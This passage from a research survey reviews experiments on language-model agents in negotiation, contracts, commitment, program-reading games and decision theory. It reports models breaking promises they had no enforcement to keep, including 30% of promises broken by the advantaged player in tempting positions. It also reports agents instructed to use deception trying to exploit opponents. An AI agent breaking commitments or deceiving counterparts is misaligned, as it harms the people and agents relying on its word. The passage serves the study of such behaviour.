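- On 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal alone.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

In the main version of the game, players can't hand over chips in advance. They can only promise to supply the chips for some of each other's later moves, and nothing enforces the promise. Without contracts, players failed to supply chips for 32% of the moves they had promised to cover, either by choice or because they had run out. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

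The temptation to break a promise is clearest when both squares next to the goal are the same colour. If they are blue, Red can't finish without Blue's help, while Blue may no longer need anything from Red. In these positions, the player with the advantage broke 30% of its promises.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game began. A tile contract lists squares and which player will pay for the other's move onto each one. The payment is automatic, and a player who can't make it immediately scores zero. A natural-language contract covers the same kind of deal without listing the squares. Another language model rereads the whole negotiation at each move and decides whether the deal covers that move. In a points contract, each player can promise the other up to 20 of the points it will earn by reaching the goal.

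These are the averages over all boards and all six models:

| | Both players reach the goal | Share of the highest possible joint score |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 77% |
| Tile contract | 79% | 89% |
| Natural-language contract | 57% | 75% |
| Points contract | 62% | 78% |

Enforceable promises about specific moves therefore helped, but a loosely worded contract could do harm. On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract but only 46% of the time with a natural-language one. These contracts covered about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed, so the players had to arrange the rest during the game. However, they proposed only 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with 3.0 under tile contracts. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under tile contracts.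 The models seem to have relied on contracts that didn't cover enough of what they needed.

On asymmetric boards, the tile contract raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Red could have asked for something in return for its help, but mostly didn't. Without a contract, the players never both did better on these boards than they would have without interacting. With tile contracts, both did better only 6% of the time, and with points contracts, 10%. Nearly half of the tile contracts on these boards gave each side the same number of squares, even though only Blue needed any.

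### What the opening side gained

Red always opened the negotiation. Under points contracts, it got about 60% of the negotiated points. For example, Blue might promise Red 12 points and Red might promise Blue 8. This happened even on independent and mutually dependent boards, where neither side has a stronger position. Under tile contracts, the two sides got nearly equal shares, even on asymmetric boards.

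Wyse and colleagues suggest that this reflects a first-mover advantage. Greater capability can't explain it, since every model played against a copy of itself. But Red always went first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of going first from the rest of Red's role, such as its name or its place in the instructions. Reversing the order on half of the boards would have separated them.

Even if making the first proposal caused the whole difference, that would not be an advantage from committing first. Blue could refuse or make a counteroffer, the negotiation could run to eight turns, and neither player was bound until both had accepted. Schelling's house buyer gains because the seller can no longer change the buyer's limit. Red's opening proposal looks more like an anchor, a figure that pulls later offers towards it. The form of the contract may matter because points can be divided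 in any proportion, while two or three squares allow few divisions between an even split and a very uneven one.

The models did press harder in some conditions. When Red gave Blue an ultimatum in a points contract on an asymmetric board, Red gained an average of 7.4 points more than it gave away. But the models chose when to issue ultimatums, so Red may have issued them when it was already winning the argument.

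Information had a clearer effect, because Wyse and colleagues varied it directly. They ran GPT-4.1 in games where each player could see the other's chips, position and best route, and in games where these were hidden. On asymmetric boards, Red's net gain from points contracts was 12.9 points when this information was visible and 5.1 when it was hidden. Knowing how badly Blue needed help allowed Red to ask for more, and Blue had no way to use that knowledge against Red. In Slepnev's game, by contrast, the better-informed side loses because its opponent can count on it to adapt.

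Both players in these games always had the same information, and each pair met only once. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board once with each type of contract. All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones might find the deals that these missed.

### Learning when to commit

The contracts above rely on models that can already negotiate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for agents to learn to negotiate through reinforcement learning. At each step, every agent proposes its next action, sees the other agents' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If everyone commits, the environment enforces the plan. If anyone declines, all the agents choose their actions freely.

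Suppose Alice and Bob face the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section and both propose to cooperate. If both commit, each gets $1,000,000. If Bob declines, they choose freely, both defect, and he gets $1,000. He can't do better by proposing to defect, since Alice would then decline. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. It isn't the only one, because if Alice always declines, Bob gains nothing by committing.

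Ordinary learning methods treat other agents as part of the environment. To help agents reach the better equilibrium, Zhu and colleagues train each agent to also consider how changing its proposals would affect the others' willingness to commit. It predicts this effect using either the others' actual decision rules or its own estimates of them. Garrabrant's learning agent, described earlier, ended up defecting because it never made this connection between its own behaviour and its opponent's response. Zhu and colleagues report higher returns in several social dilemmas than agents achieved by learning independently, by transferring rewards under contracts or by following a mediator.

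Their design also removes the race to commit. A plan binds everyone or no one, so an agent can't bind itself to an extreme demand and leave the others to adapt. This is useful where an authority can enforce the rule, but agents that can alter their own code could bind themselves without anyone's permission.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Program equilibrium depends on agents understanding each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' original names were hidden and 84% when random strings replaced nearly every name in the code. Models did worse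 on programs that randomise. A bargainer would also face a harder task than this test, since a program that cooperates with a constant cooperator might still exploit other opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten runs, the agents wrote new programs ten times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains a point for collecting any coin and loses two when the opponent collects a coin of the player's colour.

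Agents of every type generally did best against the cooperative agents, so there was moderate exploitation. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not do much better than them. This may be partly because the cooperative agents spent much of their effort on defence, writing code to counter what they had seen in the opponent's last program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the more successful types gradually became more common. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers replaced both other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were each stable, so the outcome depended on which was more common at the start.

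These results are limited evidence for program equilibrium. The programs inspected the opponent's current code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of play. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, which can support cooperation even when players can't read each other's code. The agents were also copies of one model, so the experiment didn't test whether a stronger model could hide a trap in code that a weaker one would trust.

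Lin and colleagues have a language model repeatedly rewrite its program as a best response to the opponent's, and they credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models this way. Lin and colleagues report success in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where adapting to the other side is mostly harmless. But in the demand game, the model would presumably write a program that asks for $1 whenever it reads one that always demands $9.

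### Do more capable agents take more?

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer who privately knows the demand for a product bargains with a seller over how much to buy and what to pay. They take turns making offers, and delay reduces the value of a deal. The instructions give both sides the payoff formulas, the probabilities of high and low demand, and each side's patience, but no guidance on what to offer.

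The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. The delay used up 21% to 34% of the best possible joint profit, depending on how patient the sides were.

Negotiations between models in the lowest of three capability tiers ended in a contract that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and 0% in the top tier. The losing side could have refused and kept its money, which makes this the clearer kind of loss that Oesterheld and Conitzer emphasise. But it is exploitation only if the other side used knowledge of how the loser decides, and a model can accept a bad contract because of its own arithmetic mistake.

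When both sides earned a profit, the stronger model didn't always get more of it. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the joint profit and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%, so greater capability helped slightly among one company's models. This pattern didn't hold across companies. When each company's top model sold to top models from other companies, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% of the joint profit, the lowest share of any, while Google's model kept 48%.

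Models from different companies also seem to bargain differently. When the buyer and seller used the same model, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. A model that sells cheaply to its own copy may be easy for any buyer to exploit, even if it does well on other tasks.

This may explain why an earlier demonstration suggested the opposite. In Anthropic's Project Deal, as Liang and Xu describe it, Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of employees, and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Those agents all came from one company, and Liang and Xu also find that capability helps when agents come from the same company.

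The agents' stated patience mattered much more than their capability. It accounted for 90% of the differences in how they divided the profit, counting only differences that the experiment's design produced. Capability, the buyer's private information and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%. This fits bargaining theory since Rubinstein, in which the more patient side gets more.

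It also gives firms a way to commit through an agent. A company that loses money from every week of delay can instruct its agent to bargain as if delay cost very little, much as Schelling's house buyer can send someone with no authority to pay more than $16,000. In the experiment, each side knew how patient the other had been told to be. A real opponent may not see those instructions or may not believe them. If both companies try this, the delay will still cost them money. Liang and Xu find that the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

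Other features of the instructions matter too. When agents could exchange only numbers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Liang and Xu also cite a competition organised by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents in 182,812 negotiations. The strategy in those instructions was a central influence on the results, so a more capable agent may win because someone gave it better instructions.

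### Opening, committing and capability

The experiments on language models differ in which possible sources of advantage they vary:

| | Who opens | Who commits first | Relative capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyse and colleagues | Always Red | Neither, since both accept the contract | Equal |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Neither | Neither, since both submit programs together | Equal |
| Liang and Xu | Varies | Neither, since nothing binds until they agree | Varies |

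Red's 60% is therefore at most an effect of opening, and the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini concern capability. Liang and Xu provide better evidence on opening because they varied it, and it seems to have mattered little in their negotiations. None of the three studies lets one agent commit to a demand while the other can still respond, so none directly tests whether AI agents would race to commit or exploit an opponent's readiness to adapt.

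In a fairly simple direct test, two copies of the same model could play the demand game, and one, chosen at random, could bind itself to a minimum share. Researchers could separately vary which copy speaks first and whether the other can see the commitment, then replace one copy with a stronger model. They could also recreate the conditions for a race to commit by letting both players bind themselves before either can check whether the other has done so.

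### Newcomb-like problems

An agent's decision theory can also make it exploitable, and models' answers express views on decision theory. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. It tests a model's competence with questions whose answers all decision theorists would accept, and its attitudes with questions on which theorists disagree. Attitudes varied widely between the models of the time, and models that did better on the competence questions tended to favour EDT more.

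The 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.6, described earlier, found that training can push a model towards CDT instead. The two results are compatible, since the first comes from comparing different models and the second from deliberately training one model. Together they suggest that we can't predict a future system's decision theory from its capability alone.

Answers to such questions don't show how much money a model would lose. A model that favours EDT in discussion might still buy a box in the adversarial offer, and one that defends CDT might notice the seller's record and refuse. Researchers could measure the losses by making these offers to models, using a predictor that had studied copies of those models.

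### Commitments that rule out improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk has started to test whether models would make commitments that later prevent a safe Pareto improvement. In its research agenda, DiGiovanni lists several failures to look for. A model might recommend such a commitment, misunderstand what counts as a safe Pareto improvement even when given a definition, or make a high-stakes decision without looking into the alternatives despite having time. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

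The findings so far are preliminary. DiGiovanni writes that, anecdotally, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about these improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have posted a brief report on their initial tests and are building a benchmark of how well models understand the subject. They have had very little capacity for this work. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough account of which answers are unambiguously bad.

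DiGiovanni prefers to look for unambiguous mistakes, meaning narrow failures of competence, because training models to bargain differently in general could have large harmful side effects. He thinks that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is uncertain how well the behaviour of current models will predict that of later ones.
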